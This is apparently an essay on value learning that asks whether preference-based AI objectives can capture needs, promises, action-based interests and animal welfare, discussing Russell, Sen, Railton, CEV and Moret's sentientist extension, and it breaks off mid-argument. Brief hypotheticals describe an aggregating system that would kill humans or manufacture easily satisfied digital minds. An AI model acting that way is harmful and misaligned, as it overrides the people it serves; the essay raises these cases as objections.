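# Can preference-based objectives represent interests that are not preferences?

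## Preferences, interests and learning what people value

Value learning is the part of AI research that tries to infer a system's objective from evidence about what people value, instead of writing it by hand. The evidence is mostly choices, such as picking the better of two answers, pushing a robot's arm aside or switching the machine off. A learning program infers a score that would explain these choices, and engineers then train a system to act in ways that score well.

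The method rests on the idea that people's preferences show what they value, which is older than AI. Economists and philosophers have used this idea for about a century and argued over its limits for much of that time, because some things that matter to people and other beings do not look like preferences. A baby needs clean water without ranking it above anything else. A climber does not get what she loves if a helicopter sets her down on the summit. A man may keep a promise for a reason that a ranking of his options leaves out. Whether an objective built from preferences can represent such interests depends a good deal on what one means by "preference", "interest" and especially "represent".

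### Preference orderings and utility functions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "agent A prefers X to Y". It is comparative in that liking coffee better than tea is a preference, but just liking coffee is not. It is subjective because it belongs to an agent, either a person or a group, unlike the claim that X is simply better than Y. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences through choice alone, without any reference to states of mind. Most economists did not go that far, but the term "revealed preference", meaning a preference inferred from someone's choices, is still in everyday use.

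An agent's comparisons form a preference ordering if they are complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two options, the agent ranks one at least as high as the other. They are transitive if, whenever the agent ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, it also ranks A at least as high as C. People can violate both conditions. Someone may be unable to say whether the loss of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, so their comparisons are incomplete. Transitivity can fail when a coffee drinker compares a thousand cups, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. The drinker cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups and is indifferent between them, but still prefers the first cup to the last.

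A utility function assigns a number to each option. It represents a preference ordering when u(A) > u(B) exactly if the agent prefers A to B, with equal numbers where the agent is indifferent. Only a complete and transitive ordering can have such a function, since any two numbers are comparable and "greater than" is transitive. For a finite set of options, completeness and transitivity are also enough, because each option can be assigned the number of options that rank below it. If the agent prefers A to B, then B and everything below it rank below A, so A gets the larger number.

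With infinitely many options, the two conditions may not be enough to guarantee a utility function. The standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* credits to Gérard Debreu, is a lexicographic preference, in which one good has absolute priority and no amount of a second good makes up for any loss of the first. If both goods vary continuously, no ordinary utility function represents the ordering. Roughly, each level of the first good would need its own stretch of the number line to fit different amounts of the second, and the line does not contain enough separate stretches. Some people do think that safe drinking water has this kind of priority over crops.

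So far the numbers represent only the order of the options, so 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 300 represent the same ranking. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used agents' rankings of gambles to give the distances between the numbers a meaning. If a person is indifferent between getting B for certain and a coin toss between A and C, then B's number is halfway between those of A and C. If the agent's rankings meet some further conditions, this method gives a scale like that of temperature, where differences are meaningful but the zero and the unit are arbitrary. Such an agent acts as if maximising expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities.

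### How a learner gets from choices to a reward

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes the inference in a form that covers most kinds of evidence. "Reward" is the field's usual word for the utility of a course of behaviour. The paper's example is a robot that has to cross a room with a rug in it.

The learner first needs to know what the person could have chosen. If a researcher shows someone two paths and asks which is better, the options are those two paths. If the person demonstrates a path, the options are all the paths she might have demonstrated, and if she hits the off switch, the options are hitting it and leaving it alone. The learner then maps each option to the behaviour it stands for, since only behaviour has a reward. Hitting the switch, for example, stands for the path so far, followed by standing still. Finally, the learner assumes how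 choice depends on reward and uses the person's choice to update its beliefs about the reward.

The usual assumption is the Boltzmann rule:

P(c) ∝ exp(β·E[U(c)])

P(c) is the probability that the person picks option c, and E[U(c)] is the option's expected utility for her. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by the total over all the options makes the probabilities add up to one. β measures how reliably she picks the better option. She chooses at random when β = 0, and the probability that she picks the best option approaches one as β grows without limit. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the rule as interpolating between the two.

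With two options, A and B, the rule becomes

P(A) = exp(β·U(A)) / [exp(β·U(A)) + exp(β·U(B))]

and only the difference between the two utilities matters, multiplied by β. Suppose the person gives the path around the rug a utility of 1 and the path across it a utility of 0. With β = 1 she picks the way around about 73 per cent of the time, and with β = 3 about 95 per cent.

The learner reasons in the opposite direction, from choices to preferences. Suppose it starts with two equally likely hypotheses: either the way around is better by one unit, or the way across is better by one unit because it is shorter. The person picks the way around. She had a 73 per cent chance of doing so if she cares about the rug and a 27 per cent chance if she would rather save time, so by Bayes' rule the probability that she cares about the rug rises from 50 to 73 per cent. A second choice of the same kind raises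 it to 88 per cent, and a third to 95. The learner never observes a reward; it shifts belief towards the hypothesis that makes the observed choices more probable. Both paths end at the far side of the room, so the choice between them does not show whether she cares about getting there, a point that Jeon and colleagues make about their own version of the example.

One reason for using this rule, given in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), is that it satisfies an axiom of the psychologist Duncan Luce, under which the odds between two options do not change when a third is added. Jeon and colleagues derive it as the least committal assumption about someone who settles, on average, for nearly the best option. The rule is still used, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) applies it to an agent who is still finding out which options are good. The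 agent chooses based on a running estimate of the reward, and the average error of the estimates must shrink over time. Human mistakes are often systematic and not just random, which limits what researchers can infer with this rule.

The best-known application is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training language models. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, a program fits a reward function that predicts their choices, and further training makes the model more likely to give answers with a high reward.

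### Interests that may not be preferences

"Interest" has two meanings that are easily confused. *Introduction: Utilitarianism and Interests* distinguishes what someone is "interested in" from what is "in one's interests". A farmer is interested in the rainfall forecast, while a vaccination is in the interests of a child who screams at the needle. Preferences are closely related to the first kind of interest. The question here concerns the second kind, which is a respect in which things can go better or worse for a being, whether or not that being ranks them.

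People's preferences match their interests often enough to be decent evidence of them. The two differ when someone is misinformed or has adapted her preferences to what she can get. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) reports both problems as standing objections to using preference satisfaction as a proxy for welfare. *Value, Interest, & Well-being* argues that something may serve a person's interests without improving her well-being, and may create value without serving anyone's interests. Even someone who doubts both claims can see that "valuable", "in her interest" and "what she prefers" are three different descriptions, and that it takes an argument to show that they apply to the same things.

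Suppose an AI system controls a dam and must choose among three schedules for releasing water over the coming year. One holds water back for the irrigation season, another releases it evenly from month to month, and the last sends a flood down in spring, as the river did before it was dammed. A farmer downstream has compared the schedules and ranks irrigation first, even release second and the spring flood last. Infants in the town have no opinion about schedules, but they need safe water, which the town can draw from the river only when the river is not too low. Fishers value fishing the river themselves, so a delivery of fish would be no substitute, even if it held more than they usually catch. Below the town, a wetland depends on the flow.

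Value learning is designed to find rankings, but the farmer could have different reasons for the same ranking of the schedules. He might put irrigation first for the money, or because keeping the land in the family is part of what he understands by a decent life. The difference would show if somebody offered him a generous price for the farm. A thick value, such as honesty or friendship, is one described together with the reasons and practices that give it its point. Thin notions like "good", by contrast, evaluate a thing while describing very little of it.

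The infants have a need, which is something a being must have to avoid serious harm, whatever it wants. The fishers have what may be called an action-constituted interest, which is an interest in doing something oneself that is not served if someone else brings about the same result. Values, needs and action-constituted interests are thus three candidates for interests that are not preferences. They are only candidates because a defender of preferences can reply in each case. For example, the defender can say that the fishers simply prefer fishing to receiving fish.

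The wetland raises a different problem. It would clearly change if the water stopped, but it is unclear whether it is a bearer, meaning a being or system to which a claim belongs, or just something that other parties care about. It is a non-agentic system because, like a thermostat, it does not choose means to ends in any robust sense.

### Three senses of "represent"

An objective might represent the infants' need for safe water in three senses. It encodes the need if it can give lower scores to schedules that leave the water unsafe. The need is learnable if a learner can find it in the evidence. The need is grounded in preferences if it counts in the first place because someone prefers that the infants have safe water.

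The questions of encoding, learning and grounding can have different answers. An engineer can easily encode the infants' need without consulting anyone's preferences, by adding a term that lowers the score of any schedule under which the river drops too far. Whether a learner would find the need depends on its data. The infants choose nothing, and a record of the farmer's choices alone may contain no evidence of their need, but a record of parents boiling the water or paying for bottles would contain some. Grounding is a philosophical question. If preferences are the ground, the infants' water may matter because their parents want it for them, or because the infants will one day be glad to have had it. Someone who thinks that an orphan with no one to care about her would have just as strong a claim will reject the first explanation and may well be suspicious of the second. She can consistently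 deny that preferences ground the infants' interest while agreeing that the engineer's term does its job perfectly.

Other combinations are possible too. The farmer may have a wish that he never mentions or acts on; a view that grounds interests in preferences has to count it, and no learner will find it. Conversely, a town meeting could declare that safe water has absolute priority over crop yields, in words that any learner able to use testimony could pick up, and yet no single utility function encodes that priority if both quantities vary continuously. (With only three schedules to choose from, the difficulty disappears.)

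The term "utility function" causes a good deal of confusion. A utility function assigns numbers to options, and those numbers can come from any source, such as the farmer's ranking, a paediatrician's standard for drinking water or a hydrologist's estimate of the flow that keeps a marsh alive. An objective is preference-based when its numbers come from preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers have long used the logic of preference for impersonal betterness as well, which involves nobody's preferences. A wetland can therefore figure in a utility function even though it has no preferences, and being able to score the wetland's state does not imply that the wetland matters because somebody prefers it wet.

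### How far the field relies on preferences

Preferentism is the view that preferences correctly describe what people value and are the right target for AI systems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who borrow the name from the philosophy of welfare, divide it into four theses. The first two are that people behave roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of preferences that a utility function can represent, and that rational agency consists in maximising expected utility. The other two are that aligning a system with one person means satisfying that person's preferences, and that aligning it with many people means satisfying their preferences in aggregate. The researchers call preferentism a cluster of views and argue that most approaches to alignment assume at least two of the four theses. They reject it, in large part because they think people construct their preferences from reasons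 and values.

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined how far published research fits the description. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite four highly cited papers on training AI systems. They sorted these by citation count, excluded those that mention value alignment only in passing and kept 94. Two of five co-authors read each paper and answered thirteen questions about it. Most questions offered two answers, plus "not applicable" for unclear cases.

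The reviewers found that 79 per cent of the papers neither define nor describe what they mean by values, and only 3 per cent give what the reviewers count as a thick description. Preferences stand in for values in 82 per cent of the papers, while 9 per cent start from principles. Separately, 87 per cent use utility maximisation. This figure is close to the 82 per cent, but it concerns the format in which values are represented rather than their source.

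Some of these figures are more reliable than others. Smart and colleagues put overall agreement between annotators at around 85 per cent, but the fifteen rates in their table average about 70. Annotators agreed 85.5 per cent of the time on whether a paper treats values as preferences or as principles, with a kappa of 0.47 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect). They agreed 75 per cent of the time on whether a paper defines value at all, with a kappa of 0.22. Kappa runs low when nearly every paper gets the same answer, and a version that corrects for this gives 0.71 for the first question and 0.50 for the second. On thick versus thin descriptions, annotators agreed barely more than half the time.

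The review's sample also makes it weaker evidence about alignment research as a whole, though it is good evidence of how preference-based training treats values. Three of the four starting papers are about training systems on human preferences or feedback, and papers that cite them were likely to share that focus. The reviewers themselves find the high share of utility maximisation unsurprising, since it is built into the method.

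## The view that preferences are enough

The computer scientist Stuart Russell defends the best-known version of this view in AI research. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he lists three principles, which he means as guidance for developers rather than as code. A machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences as fully as possible. The machine should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour.

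Russell's view depends heavily on how broadly he defines preferences, which "cover everything you might care about, arbitrarily far into the future". By behaviour, he means any choice between options. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he explains that he says "preferences" rather than "values" because the word seems to carry fewer preconceptions about morality. Whichever word is used, he thinks engineers shouldn't put preferences into the machine themselves, because getting them exactly right is very hard and an error could be catastrophic. He would rather have machines learn to predict which life each person would prefer, and treat those predictions as uncertain and incomplete.

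A preference over whole futures can be about duties, relationships and how people act, even though these would look out of place on a list of things to get. A father can prefer a future in which his daughter visits because she likes his company to one in which she visits just as often because she hopes to inherit. The fishers below the dam can rank a year of fishing above a year of deliveries.

### Encoding a duty with three histories

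Suppose the farmer has promised to lend a neighbour his pump in the driest month, and the month has come. Call a complete course of events a history, and suppose that only three are possible:

- L: he lends the pump, and part of his own crop fails.
- T: he keeps the pump and tells her that he is breaking his word.
- D: he keeps the pump and tells her, falsely, that it is broken.

He ranks L first, T second and D last. Counting the histories that rank below each one gives u(L) = 2, u(T) = 1 and u(D) = 0. No function of his harvest alone could represent this ranking. T and D leave him with the same crop, so it would have to give them the same number. If it increased with the harvest, it would also put L last. The function on histories avoids both problems because histories include the promise and the lie.

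The construction works for any complete and transitive ranking of finitely many histories, however the histories differ. It would fail if the farmer also ranked D above L, because the numbers would then have to satisfy u(L) > u(T) > u(D) > u(L), which is impossible. So to show that a utility function over finitely many histories cannot represent some interest, a critic has to find a comparison that people cannot make, or one that they make inconsistently. It is not enough to point out that the interest concerns a promise or a motive.

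Defenders can handle fairness in the same way. In an example from the economist Mark Machina, a mother has one treat and two children. She is equally happy for either child to have it, but she would rather toss a coin than pick one. Her preference seems to conflict with expected utility theory, because a coin toss between two outcomes of equal utility has that same utility and so cannot rank above them. Defenders reply that getting the treat by a fair toss and getting it because the mother picked you are different histories. If the first kind has a utility of 1 and the second a utility of 0, tossing the coin has the higher expected utility.

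This reply is always available, which is both a strength and a weakness. There are 13 ways to rank three histories if ties are allowed, and a utility function can represent each of them, including the ranking of a farmer who most prefers to deceive his neighbours. Any behaviour at all can be described as maximising utility if the history that actually occurs is assigned 1 and every other history 0. This is true even of a stone rolling down a hill. If the histories are detailed enough, no choice can contradict another. Someone who picks tea over coffee on Monday and coffee over tea on Tuesday has not reversed a preference, because Monday's tea and Tuesday's tea belong to different histories.

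In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) regard this flexibility as the most fundamental limitation of preference models, because a ranking can carry information about anything, including impulse purchases, addiction and pressure from other people. They would replace rankings with thick models of value, which also record why a value matters.

The format also doesn't help a learner with new cases. The numbers 2, 1 and 0 do not show where the farmer would rank a fourth history, in which he lends the pump a week late. To predict that, the learner has to assume that some features of histories, such as whether he keeps his word, matter to him and that others, such as the colour of the pump, do not. Edelman and colleagues make a similar point about asking people questions. A researcher could ask about infinitely many comparisons, and to learn whether someone values integrity,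 the researcher must already know enough about integrity to ask about truth-telling versus kindness, or about promises under pressure.

I think a defender of preferences should accept this. The format is supposed to have no content of its own, so people have to supply it. But then the encoding argument shows only that an objective can score these interests, not that preferences ground them.

### Why a preference might be what makes something matter

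Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* (2006) argues for that further claim. It starts with a universe of stars and lifeless planets, where nothing seems to matter. Something is first at stake when an organism appears, Chris, who cares only about building domino towers. Then Dorothy appears, whose only goal is to prevent domino towers and who cares twice as strongly as Chris does. Their concerns are all that brought ethics into this universe, so it seems natural to give Dorothy's twice the weight. The same reasoning for any finite number of organisms leads to preference utilitarianism, the view that the best act is the one that satisfies preferences most overall. The essay also appeals to the Golden Rule. Its author wants other people to satisfy his preferences, not always to make him happier, so he thinks he should treat them the same way.

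The empty universe example supports the view that preferences are enough less than it seems to, because people who believe that only pleasure and pain matter, or that living things have needs, would also agree that nothing is at stake there. Chris's case is a better test, but it supports the view only for readers who think the towers matter because he wants them, and not because he would be miserable without them.

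### Commitment against preference

The economist Amartya Sen argued in "Rational Fools" (1977) that people sometimes knowingly choose an option that is worse for them than another they could have had. He attributed such choices to commitment, which he distinguished from sympathy. If the thought of someone being tortured makes you ill, you act from sympathy when you try to stop it, and you will feel better if you succeed. If it doesn't make you feel any worse, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it, you act from commitment. Economists who infer people's welfare from their choices will therefore sometimes get it wrong.

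Defenders of preferences can reply that by "preference" they mean a ranking that takes everything into account. The farmer who lends his pump ranks L first, although he loses part of his crop by lending it, and neither completeness nor transitivity requires him to be selfish. Another of Sen's examples shows why the ranking has to cover histories. A polite guest takes an apple when there are two in the bowl but leaves the last one. Her choices seem contradictory if the options are just "apple" and "no apple", but not if "taking the last apple" is a separate option.

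Sen anticipated this reply and objected that it makes the theory trivial, because if people maximise their preferences by definition, they do so whatever they do. This is the same emptiness as before, so it adds no new difficulty for a defender who has already accepted it. A more serious problem is that satisfying someone's preferences no longer means benefiting him. Suppose the AI system at the dam has water for only one field. The farmer, out of commitment, prefers that his neighbour get it, and she prefers that too. A system that adds up their preferences will give her the water even if the farmer's family needs it more, because it has counted her interest twice and his not at all. Excluding preferences about other people's lives would prevent this, but the ranking would then no longer cover everything the farmer cares about, and that coverage was the attraction of Russell's proposal.

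### Idealised preferences

People also overlook things. The farmer may not know that a spring flood would wash salt out of his soil, and may never have thought about the infants' water. Defenders of the view usually try to include such needs and values by turning to idealised preferences, meaning what an agent would prefer if informed, reflective and free of error.

The economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show from their true preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a good state of mind for choosing. He also excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism and envy. The philosopher R. M. Hare asked what people would prefer if they were perfectly prudent, giving due weight to what they will want later as well as what they want now.

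Peter Railton's version is the most useful for needs. In "Moral Realism" (1986), he describes a traveller, Lonnie, who feels miserable and craves milk. Lonnie does not realise that he is dehydrated, that milk is hard to digest in his condition and that clear fluids would help. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, and for Railton this is what makes them good for him. Lonnie's need is therefore represented by a preference that his informed self would have, even though he lacks it himself. Railton asks what the informed person would want for the uninformed one because their situations differ. A farmer who knew everything would have no use for a weather forecast, but he would want his ignorant self to have one.

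Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, extended the idea to all of humanity in 2004. He proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), under which a superintelligent system would do what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, by Adrià Moret, explains how this might work. The system would build a detailed model of each person's mind and estimate how the model would change if it knew more or had longer to think. It would then act on the preferences of the changed models, to the extent that they agree.

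CEV could support giving the infants water in two ways. Informed adults would presumably want the infants to have it, and the system also extrapolates the infants' own preferences. An orphan with no one to care about her would thus still have a claim through her own extrapolated preferences. Moret sees another advantage in CEV, which is that it does not make present values permanent. He argues that it would have been a tragedy if people in the Middle Ages had been able to impose their values on everyone who came after.

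### The charge that idealising imports outside norms

Edelman and colleagues object that every such repair depends on norms that preferences do not supply. Some welfare economists, for example, disregard choices made under "ancillary conditions" such as addiction, and other researchers correct preferences for bias. Somebody has to decide which conditions are ancillary, which influences are biases and, when preferences are idealised, what "full information" is.

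Zinke's *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* quotes the philosopher Richard Arneson's definition of ideal preferences as those I would have after thorough deliberation with full pertinent information, in a calm mood, thinking clearly and making no errors of reasoning. The "no errors" condition seems harmless, but "pertinent" is harder because someone has to judge which facts bear on a decision. "Calm" is also harder, because a person who has just seen a factory farm might understand something that she will lose sight of once she calms down.

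Such decisions can matter a great deal. A religious believer might say that he does not want to doubt his god but does want to learn the truth. If his faith is mistaken, giving him full information overrides the first preference, and protecting his faith overrides the second. Both preferences are sincere, so the rule "follow his preferences" does not determine which one should prevail.

Center on Long-Term Risk concedes that there is no unique way to idealise preferences and that different ways could produce significantly different results. It recommends choosing a plausible procedure anyway, because it thinks not idealising at all would be worse. The essay's example of a perverse preference illustrates why. The signal from an artificial mind's emotional centre is reversed on the way to its motivational centre, so the mind seeks out what it finds agonising. Few people would want to satisfy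 that preference. But calling the reversal a fault means deciding that the mind's feelings are better evidence of what it wants than its behaviour is.

One reply is to let people choose the norms themselves. Yudkowsky's definition of CEV requires the system to extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would wish it to. This would help in many cases, since most people want to be free of simple mistakes. It would not help the believer, whose wishes about his own beliefs conflict. The system would also need an initial method of extrapolation to find out which method people would wish for.

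A better reply is to admit that the norms come from outside and argue that they are modest. Wanting beliefs to be true and reasoning to be valid is far from a theory of the good life, and people with very different values can agree to it. This seems right for Lonnie, who is wrong about a plain fact and already wants to feel better. It becomes less convincing as the idealised person differs more from the actual one. A procedure that makes someone wiser and more reflective has to use some idea of what wisdom is, and that idea is part of why the resulting preferences count.

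### Beings that cannot rank futures

Russell's first principle mentions only human preferences. According to Moret, Russell holds that these preferences already include concern for animals' well-being, and that this concern, combined with a machine's less short-sighted decisions, might be enough to protect animals. Moret also reports that Russell doubts humans should build a machine that cares about animals directly, because it would then care about them more than humans do. On this approach, the pain of an otter in the wetland counts only to the extent that people want otters to do well, and would stop counting if people stopped caring, even if the otter were in just as much pain.

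Preferentists do not have to accept that. An essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk describes a universe that contains only a mouse in pain. The mouse presumably does not think "I wish this would stop", but its pain still matters to it, which the essay counts as an implicit preference. How widely this reply applies depends on what animals can prefer.

Some evidence suggests that animals can at least tell a bad state from a better one. Carey and Fry (1995) used food rewards to train pigs to press one lever repeatedly when a drug had made them anxious and to alternate between two levers when they were not anxious. The pigs then applied the rule to anxiety from other causes. Rats that have learned to recognise the effects of an anxiety-inducing drug respond in the same way after exposure to a predator, defeat by a rival or physical restraint. Anti-anxiety drugs block this response. These results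 suggest that the animals respond to the anxiety itself and not to a side effect of the drug. This does not prove that they are aware of the anxiety, since people can respond correctly to images that they do not consciously see.

There is much less evidence that animals have preferences about the more distant future. Crows, jays and apes show signs of planning ahead, but few other animals do. The philosopher Michael Plant (2020) grants that dogs may have likes, dislikes and desires, but doubts that they can judge how satisfied they are with their lives as a whole, because this requires choosing a standard and applying it to everything that has happened. One could count a dog's current feelings as a very short-sighted judgement of its life, though that stretches the meaning of "judgement". Russell wants machines to predict which life a person would prefer, but there may be no fact about which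 life a rat would prefer, even though there are facts about which situations it tries to escape.

### Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Moret proposes extrapolating the animals' preferences as well. His proposed goal, Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition (SCEV), is to do what all sentient beings, present and future, would agree they want if they had much longer to think about it in more ideal circumstances. He starts from the premise that designers cannot leave the system to work out whose volitions to extrapolate, because the answer affects everything the system does afterwards.

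Moret then imagines two narrower versions of CEV. One extrapolates only the wishes of the chief executive whose laboratory builds the system, and the other only those of men. The executive might, on reflection, care about everyone equally, but Moret argues that we would still reject the proposal because he might not, and everyone else would bear the consequences. The same reasoning applies to a version that extrapolates only human wishes. The risk there is greater, because people tend to care less about beings that are unlike them, and factory farming shows how much suffering they will tolerate for small benefits. Moret worries about suffering on an astronomical scale, for instance if people spread wildlife to other planets or run vast numbers of simulated minds. Digital minds would probably be cheaper to copy than humans are to raise, and it would be harder to tell whether they were suffering.

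Someone who already thinks that animals matter will accept the analogy, but someone who does not can say that the executive's version is bad because it leaves out people, and that squirrels are not people. Moret relies here on wide agreement among philosophers that sentience is enough for moral standing. That premise is reasonable, but it is not a preference of the beings whose volitions the system would extrapolate. Defenders of a human-only CEV cannot get their rule from preferences either, since they would first have to decide whose preferences to consult. Any objective that combines preferences needs some basis other than preferences for deciding whose preferences count.

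Yudkowsky argued for including only existing humans, partly because the extrapolated wishes of animals might be very different from ours and have consequences we would dislike. He also thought it would be unfair for the programmers to include animals, because this would favour people who care about animals over people who do not. Moret replies that Yudkowsky would include children and people who have never heard of AI, even though they have no more say in the decision than animals do.

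It is unclear how to extrapolate a squirrel's preferences. Moret assumes that all sentient beings want, at a minimum, to have good experiences and avoid bad ones. Suppose that a squirrel wants to get away from a vet with a needle. The system builds a model of the squirrel's mind and adds the belief that the injection will prevent weeks of illness. Given this belief, the squirrel's desire to avoid pain favours the injection. So far the procedure resembles Railton's treatment of Lonnie, since it corrects a belief without changing the aim. It would cover many of an animal's needs.

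The next step is to let the model reflect on its aims, but squirrels do not reflect on theirs. The system would have to add that capacity, along with some tendency to weigh next winter against today, or other squirrels against itself. Different additions would lead to different preferences, and nothing in the squirrel determines which is correct. Moret admits that the results may be weird and that nobody knows yet what they would look like. He points out that humans also lack the capacities they would need to work out their own extrapolated volitions. But people do change their minds after thinking and talking things over, so a system has some evidence of how their reflection tends to go, and it has no such evidence for squirrels.

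Moret's main argument can still hold despite this problem, because it relies very little on the details of the extrapolation. A wish not to suffer intensely would probably persist however one modelled the squirrel's reflection. He uses the same point against the worry that extrapolated predators would have violent preferences. The system would also include their prey, he says, whose desire to avoid extreme suffering would weigh heavily against those preferences.

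Very large populations pose a harder problem. The world has an estimated 20 quadrillion ants, or roughly 2.5 million for every human. If ants are sentient and each counts as much as a person, human wishes would have almost no effect on the outcome. A related thought experiment imagines a huge alien civilisation whose members mildly dislike our existence. With enough of them, their combined distaste would outweigh our will to live, and a system that simply added up volitions would kill us as soon as it discovered them. A defender of SCEV can reply that extrapolated ants and aliens may want something else, and that a system designed to find agreement would search for an outcome acceptable to everyone, but neither reply offers a guarantee. A human-only CEV would exclude the ants and the aliens, but it could still let many people with mild wishes outvote a few with a great deal to lose. Extrapolation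 does not settle how much weight uncertain or very numerous claimants should get, which is a question about aggregation.

Moret concludes only that there are strong reasons to build SCEV, which other reasons might outweigh. One reason against building it is that an attempt could go slightly wrong. For example, a system meant to care about digital minds might create many of them and then fail to detect their suffering. Pushing for the proposal could also provoke a backlash that leaves animals worse off.

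### Satisfying preferences by changing them

Moret proposes that the system should, at each moment, follow the extrapolated volitions of the beings that exist at that moment. These beings would know that the volitions of any minds they create will count later, so they would have reason to be careful. He rejects a simpler rule, under which the system would choose whatever best satisfies the beings that will exist after it has acted. The system could then create enormous numbers of digital minds with wishes that are very easy to satisfy, and neglect everyone else.

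A system could also exploit this weakness by changing existing minds instead of creating new ones. Zinke describes two ways to make a preference match the world. If Ann prefers an apple and has a banana, we can give her an apple or make her prefer the banana. If only the amount of preference satisfaction matters, neither way is better in itself.

Sometimes changing a preference does seem right. Zinke describes a teenager who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons won't improve. Her parents would do well to interest her in painting or sport. Likewise, if a couple want to spend their honeymoon together but one prefers the sea and the other the mountains, one of them has to change their preference before both can be satisfied.

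But Zinke also imagines a preference adjustment machine that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and gives her the strongest possible preference for whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, she will passionately want it to be even. Using the machine on everyone would produce the greatest possible satisfaction for the people who exist, so preference utilitarians would seem to have a duty to do it, though most of them would presumably not want to.

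An obvious defence is that people have preferences about their preferences, and Ann does not want anyone to tamper with hers. Zinke replies that the machine can change that preference first. Ann then no longer minds when it changes the others, and none of her preferences goes unsatisfied.

Russell's emphasis on whole futures allows a stronger defence. In one possible history, someone plugs Ann into the machine tonight, and in another, nobody does. The first is better by the preferences she will have tomorrow in each history, because the machine will make her want whatever is the case. It is worse by the preferences she has today, because she ranks the whole history in which the machine rewrites her mind below the one in which it doesn't. The order of the machine's changes doesn't matter, because her present ranking covers all of them.

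This defence depends on giving priority to present preferences, but preference utilitarians often appeal to later ones. An essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk does so in discussing someone who takes a high risk of contracting HIV for a moment's pleasure. It argues that the person's future selves also have preferences and would prefer not to be ill. A view that counts Ann's future selves when they would regret her choice cannot ignore them just because they would be content with it. Holding present preferences fixed is not always good, either. A five-year-old's present preferences would rule out much of school. But relying on the preferences that children end up with would justify almost any upbringing that left them satisfied, including indoctrination.

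Zinke considers a rule that would avoid both extremes by satisfying people's actual preferences first and changing them only where satisfying them is impossible. The rule gives sensible answers about the pop star and the machine. But she doubts that preference utilitarians can justify it in their own terms, because its appeal seems to come from autonomy, or from the idea that people should shape their own preferences. Adaptive preferences, where people come to want only what they can get, raise the same difficulty without any machine. Ann may value her autonomy, in which case an objective can encode that preference and a learner might infer it. But if it would still be wrong to plug her in once she had stopped valuing autonomy, her preferences at that point cannot be what makes it wrong.

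## The view that values are reasons, not rankings

Ann might say that she doesn't want a machine to rewrite her preferences because she wants to make up her own mind, or because permanent contentment would cut her off from what is really happening to her. An objective that ranks one history below another contains her conclusion but neither of these reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who hold that people construct preferences from reasons and values, think this omission undermines preferentism as a whole.

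On this view, "reasons" include desires such as wanting to avoid pain, judgements such as finding a film artistic enough to be worth watching, and even decisions such as settling on a career. Many of these reasons draw on thick concepts such as honesty. Someone who wants to be honest needs some idea of what honesty involves to act on that desire. "Prefers" can mean that a person is disposed to choose an option, likes it more or judges it better overall, but in each case the word only identifies the favoured option.

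### The four theses and what they leave out

One of the four theses of preferentism is that people behave roughly as if they were maximising a utility function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that such a function leaves out people's reasons, and that the reward functions common in machine learning leave out even more. A reward function of this kind scores each moment separately and adds up the scores:

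U(ξ) = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T)

Here ξ is a whole course of events, and s and a are the situation and the action at each step. If the farmer leaves his pump in his shed in the driest month, the reward for doing so is the same whether or not he has promised to lend it, unless the description of the situation includes the promise.

Another thesis equates rational agency with maximising expected utility. We can use that theory to derive preferences about means from basic preferences, but not to work out why animals' lives matter or when a democracy may give up equality for efficiency. It also requires complete preferences, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a person can be rational without them.

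On the preferentist view, a system that serves one person should aim to satisfy that person's preferences. Idealising those preferences can deal with changes in preference that come from learning, but some changes involve neither learning nor error. Someone who takes up the cello in order to come to love it may be fully informed before and after, yet rank things differently afterwards. In that case, the objective has no single ranking to represent.

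For a system that serves many people, the aim is to satisfy their preferences in aggregate, which some researchers defend with a theorem of Harsanyi's. But the word "preference" is used for answers to different questions. Suppose researchers ask users whether they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Their answers are decent evidence of what they would enjoy, but not of whether they think a model should generate them, all things considered.

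A preferentist could accept much of this and respond by asking people better questions. The objection about completeness is harder to avoid because it holds no matter how good the questions are.

### Two careers and a small raise

A fisher's daughter has to choose between taking over the family boat (F) and training as a nurse (N). After a year of thought, she cannot say that either is better. Then the hospital raises the salary slightly. She clearly prefers nursing with the raise (N+) to nursing without it, but she still cannot say that N+ is better than F.

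No utility function represents her preferences. She prefers nursing with the raise (N+) to nursing without it (N), so u(N+) must be greater than u(N). If the boat's utility, u(F), were greater than u(N), she would prefer the boat to nursing without the raise, and she doesn't. If u(F) were less than u(N), she would prefer nursing without the raise to the boat, and she doesn't. If u(F) and u(N) were equal, u(N+) would be greater than u(F), so she would prefer nursing with the raise to the boat, and she doesn't.

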